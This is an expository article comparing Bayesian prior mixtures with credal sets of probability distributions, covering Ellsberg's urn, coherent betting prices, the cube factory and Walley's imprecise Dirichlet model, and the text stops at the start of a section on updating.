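# Averaging over a prior versus using a set of probability distributions

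## What the two approaches do with unknown odds

Averaging over a prior and keeping a set of probability distributions are two ways to represent beliefs and make decisions when the odds are unknown. Someone betting on a bent coin, for example, has many candidate odds and no obvious way to pick one. The first approach, used in Bayesian statistics and decision theory, weights each candidate and averages them into a single distribution. The second, which statisticians and philosophers study as imprecise probability, keeps the candidates separate and works out what a bet is worth across the whole range. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, builds on the second approach.

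### Distributions, priors and credal sets

Both approaches start from a list of states, the mutually exclusive ways things could turn out. A probability distribution p gives each state ω a number p(ω) that is zero or more, and the numbers sum to 1. The probability of an event is the sum over the states in which it happens. If a bet f pays f(ω) in state ω, its expected value under p is

E_p(f) = Σ p(ω) f(ω).

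Money is a poor measure of what some outcomes are worth, so decision theorists usually replace each payoff with its utility u, a number measuring how much the agent values it. The expected utility is then Σ p(ω) u(f(ω)). In the $1 bets below, a win has utility 1 and a loss has utility 0, so a bet's expected utility is the chance of winning it.

Now suppose the agent has several candidate distributions p₁, …, pₙ and does not know which is right. Each candidate is a hypothesis. A prior is a probability distribution over the hypotheses, held before the agent sees any data: it gives them weights w₁, …, wₙ that sum to 1. The Bayesian mixture m is the single distribution that results from averaging with those weights:

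m(ω) = w₁p₁(ω) + … + wₙpₙ(ω).

Expected values average in the same way, so E_m(f) = w₁E_p₁(f) + … + wₙE_pₙ(f). A Bayesian who faces a single bet can therefore ignore the separate hypotheses and use m alone. Two agents with different priors but the same mixture will assign that bet the same value.

The alternative is a credal set: a nonempty, closed, convex set C of probability distributions that represents what the agent believes. (Closed means that the set includes its own boundary; convexity gets its own explanation below.) In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), Seamus Bradley compares such a set to a committee, with each distribution as the opinion of one member. A bet now has a range of expected values, and the two ends of the range have names. The lower expectation is the smallest expected value that any distribution in the set gives to the bet,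 and the upper expectation is the largest:

L(f) = min E_p(f) over all p in C

U(f) = max E_p(f) over all p in C

L and U determine each other, since U(f) = −L(−f). For an event such as rain, the upper probability is 1 minus the lower probability of no rain. If a prior puts all its weight on members of C, the mixture is also a member of C, and the expected value of f under the mixture is between L(f) and U(f).

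These numbers can also be read as prices. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian probabilist, derived the laws of probability from betting behaviour by assuming that a coherent person has one fair price for each gamble and will buy or sell at that price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* recounts that the statistician C. A. B. Smith dropped that assumption in 1961 and let the buying and selling prices differ. The lower expectation becomes the most the agent would pay for the gamble, and the upper expectation the least for which the agent would sell it. At prices between the two, the agent neither buys nor sells. By the envelope theorem, a person's buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lower expectations of some set of probability distributions. "Coherent" here means that the agent never prices a gamble below its worst payoff, doubling a gamble doubles its price,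 and the price of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate prices.

The two approaches differ formally on that last requirement. The value of two bets together always equals the sum of their separate values under a single distribution, but it can be greater under a credal set.

### The three-colour urn

The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent bets on the color of one ball drawn at random, choosing first between red and black, and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Ellsberg's prize was $100, but a prize of $1 makes the arithmetic easier.

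The chance of red is 1/3. If the chance of black is b, the chance of yellow is 2/3 − b, and b can lie anywhere from 0 (no black balls) to 2/3 (sixty black balls). The credal set contains every distribution (1/3, b, 2/3 − b) for red, black and yellow, with b in that range.

| $1 bet on | Expected value | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Value under a uniform prior on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
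| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | b | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the act with the highest lower expectation. The agent therefore bets on red rather than black (lower expectations of 1/3 and 0), and on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow" (2/3 and 1/3). Ellsberg found these choices to be "a very frequent pattern" among the people he asked. A smaller group made the opposite choices, taking the bet with unknown odds both times.

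A Bayesian with a uniform prior treats every value of b between 0 and 2/3 as equally likely, so the average of b is 1/3. Counting whole balls gives the same answer, because if each number of black balls from 0 to 60 has weight 1/61, the average is 30 out of 90, or 1/3. The mixture is therefore (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as for an urn known to hold thirty balls of each colour, and the Bayesian is indifferent between the two bets in each pair.

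No prior combined with expected utility yields the common pattern. Let m be the average of b under any prior. The bet on black is then worth m, and the bet on "red or yellow" is worth 1 − m. Preferring red to black requires m to be below 1/3, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires 1 − m to be below 2/3, which means m must be above 1/3.

The credal set avoids the problem because the two ambiguous bets have their worst cases at opposite ends of the range. A bet on black does worst when the urn has no black balls, and a bet on "red or yellow" does worst when there are sixty. A critic can fairly object that the maximin agent reasons as though b were 0 for one bet and 2/3 for the other. A defender can reply that the agent never believed either value and wants a guarantee for each bet separately. Bets on black and on yellow each have a lower expectation of 0, but together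 they have an expectation of exactly 2/3, because the black and yellow balls always total sixty. Writing the belief as two separate intervals, 0 to 2/3 for black and 0 to 2/3 for yellow, leaves out this link.

The minimum is over expected values, not payoffs. All four bets can lose, so an agent who compared only the worst possible payoffs would find them equal. Ellsberg made this point against the decision rules of his day, several of which assumed complete ignorance. But someone facing the urn knows that one third of the balls are red, which rules out most conceivable distributions.

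The remaining uncertainty is Knightian, meaning that the agent has no grounds to assign probabilities. That lack of grounds is open to argument, as Ellsberg himself pointed out. A subject can always ask whether and how the experimenter rigged the urn, and turn the answers into weights. Ellsberg granted that this might produce a composite distribution, but he claimed that the subject must still judge how much all the evidence behind the weights is worth, and that relative likelihoods cannot express this judgement. If they could, the judgement would already have changed the weights.

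### How people choose, and what follows from it

The choices matter because they conflict with the best-known foundation for Bayesian decision theory, the axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. One of them, the sure-thing principle, requires that a preference between two acts stay the same when both acts change by the same amount in the same event. The second pair of bets is the first pair with a $1 prize for yellow added to each side, so anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". In support of the principle, one can argue that the choice makes no difference if yellow comes up, and that the two decisions are identical if it does not. Against it, one can object that the added prize turns the unknown chance of winning the bet on black into a known one, and does the reverse to the bet on red.

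Ellsberg collected his answers informally, from colleagues and at seminars, so they are weak evidence about people in general. He was interested that many respondents kept to their choices after he had shown them the conflict with the axioms. The economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson obeyed the axioms, or said they would, but Savage himself violated them when Ellsberg tested him. Ellsberg described the behaviour as conservative, in that people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates imply.

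Later experiments have mostly reproduced the pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is robust among experimental subjects though far from universal, and some studies find it rarer than the textbooks suggest. One of these, *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, used an urn of ten red balls and twenty that were black or white. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offered a Bayesian explanation of the data in 2009. They argued that people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet often has an advantage. A person who suspects that the other side can manipulate the odds may avoid the ambiguous bets while using a precise probability model of the game.

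The urn example shows that the two approaches can give different advice to agents who have the same information, but it doesn't settle how an agent ought to choose. The popularity of a bet on red is no argument for credal sets as an ideal, just as Savage's axioms would not be right merely because most people obeyed them.

### What the average keeps and what it loses

A common objection to the Bayesian mixture is that it treats knowing that the odds are even the same as knowing nothing about them. Ellsberg's other example illustrates this with two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Most of his respondents had no preference between the colours within either urn, but preferred to draw from the first urn whichever colour they were betting on. A Bayesian who gives red and black equal probability in both urns has no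 reason to prefer either urn.

The objection holds for a single draw but not for a series. Suppose someone draws two balls from the same urn, replacing the first before drawing the second. For the known urn, the chance that both are black is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25 per cent. For the unknown urn, if the prior treats all 101 possible compositions as equally likely, the chance rises to 33.5 per cent, because a first black ball is evidence that the urn contains many of them. The prior therefore does represent the agent's ignorance, in how it relates one draw to the next, but this makes no difference to an agent who bets on only one draw.

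The result of the same calculation depends on what the "uniform" prior is uniform over. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, recount an objection that John Maynard Keynes raised in 1921 against the principle of insufficient reason, the rule that an agent with no reason to favour any possibility should give them all equal probability. The rule could apply to the ratio of colours in the urn or to the colour of each ball. If each ball is independently as likely to be black as red, the urn almost certainly holds close to fifty of each, and the chance of two black draws falls to 25.25 per cent. Both priors express ignorance and give 50 per cent for a single draw, but they differ by more than eight percentage points for two black draws. The credal set of all compositions avoids the choice between them, but its range for two black draws runs from 0 to 100 per cent.

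### Why the sets are convex

A set of distributions is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, meaning that whenever p and q are in the set, so is λp + (1 − λ)q for every λ between 0 and 1. The urn set is convex, since any average of two permitted values of b is another permitted value. If a reliable witness reports that the sixty other balls are either all black or all yellow, only b = 0 and b = 2/3 remain. The smallest convex set that contains those two distributions, their convex hull, is again the whole range from 0 to 2/3.

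Filling in the middle looks like throwing away what the witness reported. For an agent who follows the maximin rule it changes nothing. The expected value of any fixed bet under an average of p and q is

λE_p(f) + (1 − λ)E_q(f),

which can never be lower than the smaller of E_p(f) and E_q(f). The lower expectation of every bet is therefore the same for the two-point set as for its hull, and the maximin rule gives the same advice. Adding the boundary of a set is harmless for a similar reason. If b could come as close to 0 as one likes without reaching it, the guaranteed value of a bet on black would still be 0. This is also why it does no harm to let b take any value in the range, when a real urn with sixty uncertain balls allows only 61.

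Isaac Levi, the philosopher who named credal sets, had a different reason for convexity. He saw the set as a way to suspend judgement between conflicting opinions, and held that someone who suspends judgement between p and q should not rule out any compromise between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes his case for weighted averages, as opposed to other compromises, as less than clear. It also notes the puzzle that averaging can make events dependent even when both opinions treat them as independent. For example, two draws with replacement from the urn are independent if it holds no black balls, and also if it holds sixty. But if the two distributions are averaged with equal weight, the chance of black is 1/3 on each draw and 2/9 on both, twice the 1/9 that independence requires. An agent who is sure that the draws are independent therefore has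 reason to record that judgement separately from the convex hull, whatever the maximin rule implies for a given bet.

### Realizability and regret

When an agent learns from repeated experience, the learning problem is realizable if the true environment, the process that produces the observations, is one of the agent's hypotheses. Otherwise the agent is misspecified.

Suppose a learner watches a long series of draws from an urn and assumes that each draw independently has the same unknown chance of being black. If the person running the game replaces the ball and shakes the urn after each draw, some value of that chance is correct and the problem is realizable. If the person secretly makes every even-numbered draw black and picks the odd-numbered ones by a complicated private scheme, no value is correct, and a prior over the values can only average wrong hypotheses. The learner could add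 the exact scheme as a hypothesis, but would have to think of it first, and it may be too complicated to write down. With a set of distributions, the learner can use a less detailed hypothesis, such as "even-numbered draws are black, and the odd-numbered ones may follow any pattern." The credal set this describes contains the truth and is enough for the learner to win every second bet.

Regret measures how much a learner loses by not knowing the environment from the start. It is the reward a stated benchmark would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. Suppose the three-colour urn holds 45 black balls, so b is 1/2, and the learner bets $1 on red or black in each of ten rounds. An agent who knew the contents would bet on black every time and expect $5. A learner who bets on red four times before switching to black expects 4 × 1/3 + 6 × 1/2, about $4.33, so the regret is 67 cents.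 Learning theorists usually study how regret grows with the number of rounds. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

The meaning of a regret figure depends largely on the benchmark. An agent who knew only the credal set and followed the maximin rule would bet on red every time and be sure of an expected $3.33. The same learner has a regret of minus $1 against that benchmark. Theorems about credal sets often use this second kind of benchmark, so their regret bounds are not directly comparable with bounds that measure the learner against an agent with full knowledge.

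### From Keynes to infra-Bayesianism

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes argued that only some probabilities have numerical values and that some pairs of probabilities cannot be ranked. In his example, a person setting out for a walk may find rain neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely. Machina and Siniscalchi call his theory the earliest formal statement of beliefs that are not probabilities. Keynes did not propose sets of distributions, and it is uncertain whether he would have approved of them, because he took probability to be a logical relation between propositions.

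The economist Frank Knight published *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* in the same year, and his name became attached to the idea somewhat unfairly. Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate probabilities or measure them from frequencies, from uncertainty, where they cannot. But as Machina and Siniscalchi explain, he thought that people also form estimates under uncertainty and act on them as they would on any other probability. Knight considered an urn of red and black balls in unknown numbers and concluded that a man who had to bet on it would act as if the chances were equal, which is the Bayesian answer. Ellsberg found the passage long after he had begun his own research, and noted that his respondents contradicted it.

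By 1961, Frank Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage had shown how to infer a person's probabilities from their choices, provided the choices obeyed certain axioms. Ellsberg described cases where thoughtful people did not want to obey those axioms. Moscati (2024), in *Ellsberg 1961*, reviews the large experimental and theoretical literature that Ellsberg's article started.

Philosophers and statisticians meanwhile developed the theory of sets of probability distributions. From 1974 onwards Levi defended holding such a set, called a credal set, as a reasonable state of mind. In his view, a person can decline to give a precise probability because they see clearly that the evidence does not justify one. Others treat imprecision as a failure of introspection, in which the person has an exact probability but cannot identify it. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991)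 developed a full theory of statistics from buying and selling prices and did much to make "imprecise probability" the usual name. The researchers who followed him have held their own conferences since 1999.

In economics, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) gave the maximin rule the kind of foundation that Savage had given expected utility. They replaced Savage's kind of axioms with weaker ones and proved that an agent satisfies them exactly when it ranks acts by their minimum expected utility over some nonempty, closed and convex set of distributions. The agent's choices determine that set uniquely unless it is indifferent between all acts.

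Kosoy and Appel applied these tools to a problem about learning. An agent that is part of a large and complicated world cannot include an exact description of that world among its hypotheses, so its learning problem is not realizable in the ordinary sense. Infra-Bayesianism replaces the exact hypotheses with set-valued ones, each of which may describe some features of the environment and leave the rest unspecified. Its credal sets are a special case of infradistributions, which Kosoy and Appel introduced to make updating consistent.

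## Writing down a prior or a set of distributions

Before an agent can calculate anything, someone has to choose the numbers that go into its prior or credal set. At a minimum, the agent should avoid sure loss, meaning that no bookmaker can combine bets at the prices those numbers imply so that the agent loses money whatever happens.

### One price or two

De Finetti applied the test to an agent who names one price for each gamble and will buy or sell at that price. Suppose one bet pays $1 if a building project finishes late and another pays $1 if it doesn't. An agent who prices them at 60 and 50 cents will pay $1.10 for the pair and collect $1. An agent who prices them at 40 and 50 cents will sell the pair for 90 cents and pay out $1. The agent avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $1. By the same reasoning, the price of any two gambles together must equal the sum of their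 separate prices, and a gamble that cannot lose must not have a negative price. Prices with these properties are the expected values under a single probability distribution. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) cites Walley for the theorem that an agent with one price per gamble is coherent exactly when it avoids sure loss.

Walley's agent names a buying price L(f) and a selling price U(f), which makes the test easier to pass. The agent avoids sure loss as long as, under at least one distribution, the expected value of every gamble lies between its two prices. Suppose the agent would pay up to 20 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the project finishes early, up to 30 cents for the same bet on late, and up to 40 cents for the same bet on "early or late". A distribution of 0.3 for early, 0.3 for on time and 0.4 for late is compatible with all three limits,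 so no bookmaker can use them to guarantee the agent a loss. But the agent has overlooked that buying the first two bets amounts to buying the third for 50 cents, which is more than its 40-cent limit.

Coherence rules out such oversights. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda, 2008) explains coherence as the requirement that the agent's other acceptable bets never imply a higher buying price than the one the agent stated. "Prevision" was de Finetti's word for a fair price. By the envelope theorem, coherent buying prices are the lower expectations of a credal set, and *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) explains that each coherent system of prices matches exactly one such set.

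That match requires prices for gambles in general, because prices for events can fit more than one set. For example, suppose an agent knows only that a bag holds at least twice as many black balls as yellow ones, and that any others are red. Prices for bets on single colours or pairs of colours record only that yellow has a probability of at most 1/3. A bag that is 2/3 red and 1/3 yellow satisfies that limit but contradicts what the agent knows, because it has no black balls. To record the full belief, the agent has to accept a gamble that pays $1 on black and loses $2 on yellow.

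The two theories differ in one assumption. De Finetti's agent is willing, at almost any price, to choose between buying the gamble and selling it, so L(f) = U(f) for every gamble. Coherence already gives

L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g) and U(f + g) ≤ U(f) + U(g).

If L and U are the same, both inequalities become equalities and the credal set shrinks to a single distribution.

The threat of sure loss is no reason to make this assumption. An agent with two prices accepts fewer bets, and *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) points out that if bets based on a precise probability are safe, more cautious ones must be too. The dispute is therefore about whether a rational agent must always be ready to trade. A behaviourist can argue that people have to take or leave an offer, so whatever they do reveals a preference. Against this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that indecision and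 indifference respond differently to small improvements. Someone who is indifferent about selling a bet at 30 cents will gladly sell at 31, but someone who cannot say whether the bet is worth 10 cents or 60 may turn down both offers.

### The same probability from different evidence

The main argument for allowing a gap between the prices is that a single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. An agent might give heads a probability of 1/2 both for a coin known to be fair, which has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and for a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed. The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes the balance of the evidence (which way it points) from its weight (how much of it there is). The evidence about the two coins has the same balance but very different weight. A credal set can record this difference by containing only 1/2 for the fair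 coin but every value from 0 to 1 for the untested one.

As with Ellsberg's two urns, a Bayesian can reply that the weight of evidence affects how much the probability changes over a series of tosses, though it makes no difference to a single bet. Under a uniform prior over the bias, a single head raises the untested coin's probability of heads from 50 to about 67 per cent. After fifty heads in a hundred tosses, another head raises it only from 50 to 50.5 per cent.

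The width of a set doesn't perfectly measure the weight of evidence either. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the agent may have plenty of evidence and still need a wide range of probabilities. Philosophers also disagree about whether evidence can call for imprecision. Scott Sturgeon argues that vague evidence justifies only a vague attitude. Miriam Schoenfield replies that evidence always supports some precise probability, but that people with limited powers of calculation need not find it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Schoenfield has shown only that some imprecision comes from limited powers of calculation.

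### The cube factory

An agent can treat the two sides of an untested coin alike, but other problems have no obvious symmetry. In an example by Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and the question is how likely the next object is to be toothpaste.

Other problems have too many symmetries. In the cube factory, an example associated with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and the agent knows nothing else about them. The probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre depends on which quantity the agent's prior is uniform over. It is 1/2 if all side lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are, because a cube with a half-metre side has a face area of 1/4 of a square metre and a volume of 1/8 of a cubic metre.

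A prior that is uniform over the k-th power of the side gives the answer (1/2)^k, so choosing different positive values of k can give any answer between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the same problem in climate models, where the time that ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to the rate at which it falls. A prior that is uniform over one is not uniform over the other, though both describe essentially the same thing.

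The credal set of all distributions treats every scale alike, but it gives the small cube a probability range from 0 to 1. A set built from the priors on side and volume gives a more useful range, from 1/8 to 1/2. The agent must then justify leaving out a prior on the fourth power of the side, which gives 1/16. It could argue that lengths and volumes have a physical meaning and fourth powers don't. That is reasonable, but it is still a judgement, much like choosing a prior.

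### How Bayesians respond

One Bayesian response is a hierarchical prior, which assigns weights to the candidate distributions. With equal weights on "uniform in side" and "uniform in volume", the probability of a small cube is 5/16. If the first cube is small, the weight on "uniform in side" rises from 1/2 to 4/5, and the probability that the next cube is small rises to 0.425. Someone still has to choose the starting weights, and for a single bet only the mixture matters. The hierarchy is useful when there are repeated observations, because they can correct poor weights as long as one of the candidates is close to the truth.

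Another response is to choose the prior by a formal rule. Harold Jeffreys's rule and the later "reference priors" derive it from the statistical model of how the data arise, so that rescaling the unknown quantity doesn't change the answer. But the prior can then depend on the experimenter's plans. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, lists the Jeffreys priors for a series of successes and failures. After seven successes in ten trials, these priors give a 68.2 per cent chance of another success if the experimenter had planned ten trials, but 66.7 per cent if the plan was to stop at the seventh success. The record is the same in both cases, and many statisticians hold that it should therefore support the same conclusion, a requirement called the likelihood principle. The rule also requires a statistical model, so an agent who has none for the cubes in the cube factory cannot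 apply it.

In a sensitivity analysis, the statistician calculates the answer under several priors and checks whether the differences matter. At 60 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the cube is small is a bad purchase under the priors for side, area and volume. At 30 cents, it is worth buying under the prior for side but not under the other two, so the statistician needs more evidence or a better argument for one of the priors.

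The arithmetic is the same as for a credal set, but the interpretation may differ. A sensitivity analyst can assume that one of the priors is correct but not yet identified. Walley distinguished this case from one in which no precise probability is correct. The philosopher Katie Steele points out that the difference matters for Ellsberg's urn. If the agent really has one precise prior, its choices should be best under some member of the set. No single prior produces the common pattern of bets, so that pattern can be rational only under the interpretation that no precise probability is correct.

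### Building a set from judgements

The most direct way to build a credal set is to ask an expert for bounds. The analyst first checks that the bounds avoid sure loss, then finds the most cautious coherent bounds consistent with them, which Walley called the natural extension. For the building project, the expert gave lower bounds of 0.2 for early, 0.3 for late and 0.4 for "early or late". The natural extension raises the bound for "early or late" to 0.5.

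The set of distributions also gives a range of expected values for gambles that the expert never considered. Suppose a contract pays $100 if the project finishes early and nothing if it finishes on time, but costs $50 if it is late. The worst distribution within the bounds puts 0.2 on early and 0.8 on late, for an expected loss of $20. The best puts 0.7 on early and 0.3 on late, for an expected gain of $55. With finitely many outcomes, finding these extremes is a linear program, a standard optimization problem.

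Sets can also come from precise judgements that leave out how two events are related. If one supplier delivers on time with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.6, the probability that both do can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. Assuming independence gives 0.42, but a Bayesian who has no information about shared roads or weather has to make that assumption without it.

When the agent already has a plausible distribution p₀, it can build a set around it. A contamination set allows for a fraction ε of cases in which anything might happen:

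C = {(1 − ε)p₀ + εq : q is any distribution}

The lower expectation is then (1 − ε) times the expected value under p₀, plus ε times the worst payoff. If p₀ gives an event probability 1/2 and ε is 0.2, the event's probability ranges from 0.4 to 0.6.

The alternative is a ball around p₀, which contains every distribution within a chosen distance r. Analysts often measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

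D(p, p₀) = Σ p(ω) log(p(ω)/p₀(ω)),

which is zero when the distributions agree and grows as p puts weight where p₀ puts little. With natural logarithms and r = 0.02, an event with probability 1/2 under p₀ again has a range of about 0.4 to 0.6. The two sets look interchangeable until the agent considers a rare event. If p₀ gives a disaster a probability of one in a thousand, the upper probability is 20 per cent in the contamination set but only about 1.2 per cent in the ball. An event that p₀ rules out remains impossible everywhere in the ball, since any distribution that allows it is infinitely far away. Contamination therefore suits an agent who fears that its model has missed something, and a ball suits one who trusts the model's list of possibilities and doubts the exact numbers.

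According to Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision*, sets built around an estimate are usually meant to protect against error in estimating a true but unknown distribution. For that purpose, the analyst can use the data to choose a radius. A ball with r = 0.02 around 1/2 is about as wide as the usual 95 per cent confidence interval from 96 coin tosses, half of them heads. With more data, the analyst can choose a smaller radius. The data are much less useful for choosing ε, which stands for whatever the model omits.

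### The imprecise Dirichlet model

With the imprecise Dirichlet model, an analyst can start from ignorance and narrow the range of probabilities as observations come in. Walley (1996) introduced the model in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* for problems such as predicting the colour of the next marble drawn from a bag with unknown contents.

The model starts from a standard family of Bayesian priors for proportions, the Dirichlet distributions. Each has a strength s and an expected proportion t for the colour in question. After a draws of that colour in n draws, the probability that the next marble has it is

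(a + st)/(n + s).

The prior therefore works like s imaginary draws, of which a fraction t had that colour. A Bayesian chooses one value of t, whereas Walley fixed s and kept every value of t between 0 and 1, so the probability ranges from a/(n + s) to (a + s)/(n + s). The range is 0 to 1 before any draws. After n draws its width is s/(n + s), which falls to one half when n = s.

If s = 2 and there have been seven successes in ten trials, the range is 7/12 to 9/12, or 58.3 to 75 per cent. Laplace's rule, which uses a uniform prior on the chance of success, gives 8/12. With 700 successes in 1,000 trials, the range narrows to 700/1,002 to 702/1,002.

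| Method | 7 successes in 10 | 700 successes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's uniform prior | 66.7% | 69.96% |
| Jeffreys prior, number of trials fixed | 68.2% | 69.98% |
| Imprecise Dirichlet, s = 1 | 63.6% to 72.7% | 69.93% to 70.03% |
| Imprecise Dirichlet, s = 2 | 58.3% to 75.0% | 69.86% to 70.06% |

For the next draw, this range is also a contamination set around the observed frequency, with ε equal to s/(n + s). With s = 2, the fraction the agent leaves open is 1/6 after ten trials and about 1/500 after a thousand.

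Walley's main argument for the model was that its answers don't depend on how the analyst lists the possibilities. In his example, one of six marbles is red. If the analyst sorts marbles into "red" and "other", Laplace's rule gives red a probability of 2/8. With three listed colours it gives 2/9, and with four 2/10, even if nobody has seen the fourth. The imprecise model with s = 2 gives a range of 1/8 to 3/8 in every case.

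The analyst must still choose s. As s approaches zero, the agent learns too quickly, becoming almost certain after a single red marble that the next will be red. If s has no upper limit, the agent never learns. Bernard recommends 1 or 2, partly because the resulting ranges include the answers from several rival methods. For example, he considers the hypothesis that the chance of success is at most one half, given eight successes and two failures. Standard significance tests yield p-values (the probability of data at least as extreme if the chance is exactly one half) between 1.1 and 5.5 per cent, depending on the stopping plan and on whether the test counts the observed result as extreme. The imprecise model with s = 1 gives the hypothesis exactly that range of probabilities, and the usual Bayesian priors give values inside it. According to Bernard, Walley (2002) extended this agreement to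 a broad class of stopping rules. The argument supports a value of at least 1, but the choice between 1 and 2 depends on how much caution the analyst wants.

### What data can show about the source

So far each set has described what an agent knows. If the bag has a definite composition, learning it would shrink the set to a single distribution. Walley and Fine (1982), in *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability*, considered sources that have no single probability to learn. In their models of repeated experiments, relative frequencies tend to be unstable, and the fluctuations give some basis for estimating the range of probabilities. Cozman and Chrisman (1997), in *Learning Convex Sets of Probability from Data*, built on this work. They describe outcomes as coming from a convex set of distributions, and argue that an observer can tell this apart from a single distribution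 by looking at the sequence of outcomes.

Fröhlich and Williamson identify two signs of such a source: different subsequences can have different frequencies, and the overall frequency may never settle. Suppose the chance of heads on each toss is either 0.2 or 0.8. If the two chances alternate, the overall frequency of heads settles at 50 per cent, but the frequency settles at 20 per cent on odd-numbered tosses and 80 per cent on even-numbered ones. The overall frequency hides this difference, just as an average rate can hide differences between parts of a population. If the chances instead change in blocks, each nine times as long as everything before it, the overall frequency keeps swinging between about 25.5 and 74.5 per cent.

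Walley and Fine estimate an event's lower probability as the lowest overall relative frequency reached between observation k(n) and observation n, where k(n) also grows without limit. In the block example, a long enough window gives about 0.255 rather than 0.2, because every overall frequency still includes earlier blocks. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) explains that their guarantee for the estimator is also indirect, in that the lower probability of a miss becomes negligible compared with the lower probability of a success. Fröhlich and Williamson report a negative result about the same estimator, though they argue that it is no cause for pessimism.

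No finite record can settle whether relative frequencies will stabilize. In *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability*, Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023) prove that the values relative frequencies keep returning close to always define coherent upper expectations, but their theory concerns infinite sequences. They acknowledge that finite data can never refute the hypothesis that frequencies will eventually stabilize, though they cite experiments in which frequencies failed to do so over very long periods. Frequencies fluctuate even for a fair coin. After a hundred tosses, the standard deviation of the frequency of heads is five percentage points, so the lowest frequency in a record will usually be somewhat below one half. An analyst would therefore have to show that the swings are larger than a constant chance could plausibly produce.

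Even convincing swings are evidence only against a constant chance. A Bayesian who knows the schedule of blocks can write down a single distribution for the whole sequence, and one who doesn't can put a prior over schedules. The case for a set is stronger when an opponent controls the schedule, or when there are too many possible schedules to weigh. Separate batches of data can also strengthen the case. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) infers a credal set from several training sets.

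### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

If a set is too wide, it doesn't help the agent decide. When it contains every distribution, the lower expectation of each gamble is its worst payoff, and the agent refuses any bet that it could lose. An analyst can easily find this error before any data arrive by calculating the lower and upper expectations for the decision at hand and checking whether they rule out any options.

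Some sets of priors look reasonable at first but give a range of probabilities that never narrows. *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani, 2005) examines the imprecise Dirichlet model when the observer sometimes misreads an outcome. Without misreadings, two draws of the same colour give a range of 1/2 to 1 for that colour when s = 2. But if the observer could mistake any colour for any other, however rarely, the range stays at 0 to 1 whatever the data. This happens because of the most extreme priors. An agent who is almost certain that every marble is red will explain each green one as a misreading. In one of the paper's examples, with 12 draws of one type and 23 of another, the upper probability of the first type looks like about 0.34 when plotted across the whole set of priors, and only a close-up of the priors nearest the extreme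 shows that it is 1. An analyst could exclude those priors, but would have to defend the cutoff.

A set that is too narrow excludes the truth, and the damage takes longer to appear. The range for 700 successes in 1,000, 69.86 to 70.06 per cent, covers the probability of the next success under different priors. It is too narrow to use as a range of likely values for the true proportion, which has only about a 5.5 per cent chance of lying within it under Laplace's prior. Suppose the true proportion is 68 per cent, and the agent keeps buying bets that pay $1 on a success at its highest price, 69.86 cents. It loses nearly two cents per bet on average, but it would need about 2,500 bets before the loss reached twice its standard error.

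Raising s is a poor remedy. With s = 60, the range after a thousand trials would be about as wide as a 95 per cent confidence interval, but seven successes in ten trials would give a range of 10 to 96 per cent. Scoring the stated range against outcomes could reveal the error more systematically, but in 2024 Fröhlich and Williamson wrote that researchers still needed to develop suitable scoring rules for sets.

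## Updating on evidence

When evidence E arrives, a Bayesian replaces the probability of each event A with its probability given E, p(A | E) = p(A and E)/p(E). For a Bayesian mixture this changes two things at once. Each hypothesis pᵢ becomes pᵢ(· | E), and its weight changes from wᵢ to

wᵢ′ = wᵢpᵢ(E)/m(E), where m(E) = w₁p₁(E) + … + wₙpₙ(E).

The updated mixture averages the updated hypotheses with the new weights:

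m(A | E) = w₁′p₁(A | E) + … + wₙ′pₙ(A | E).

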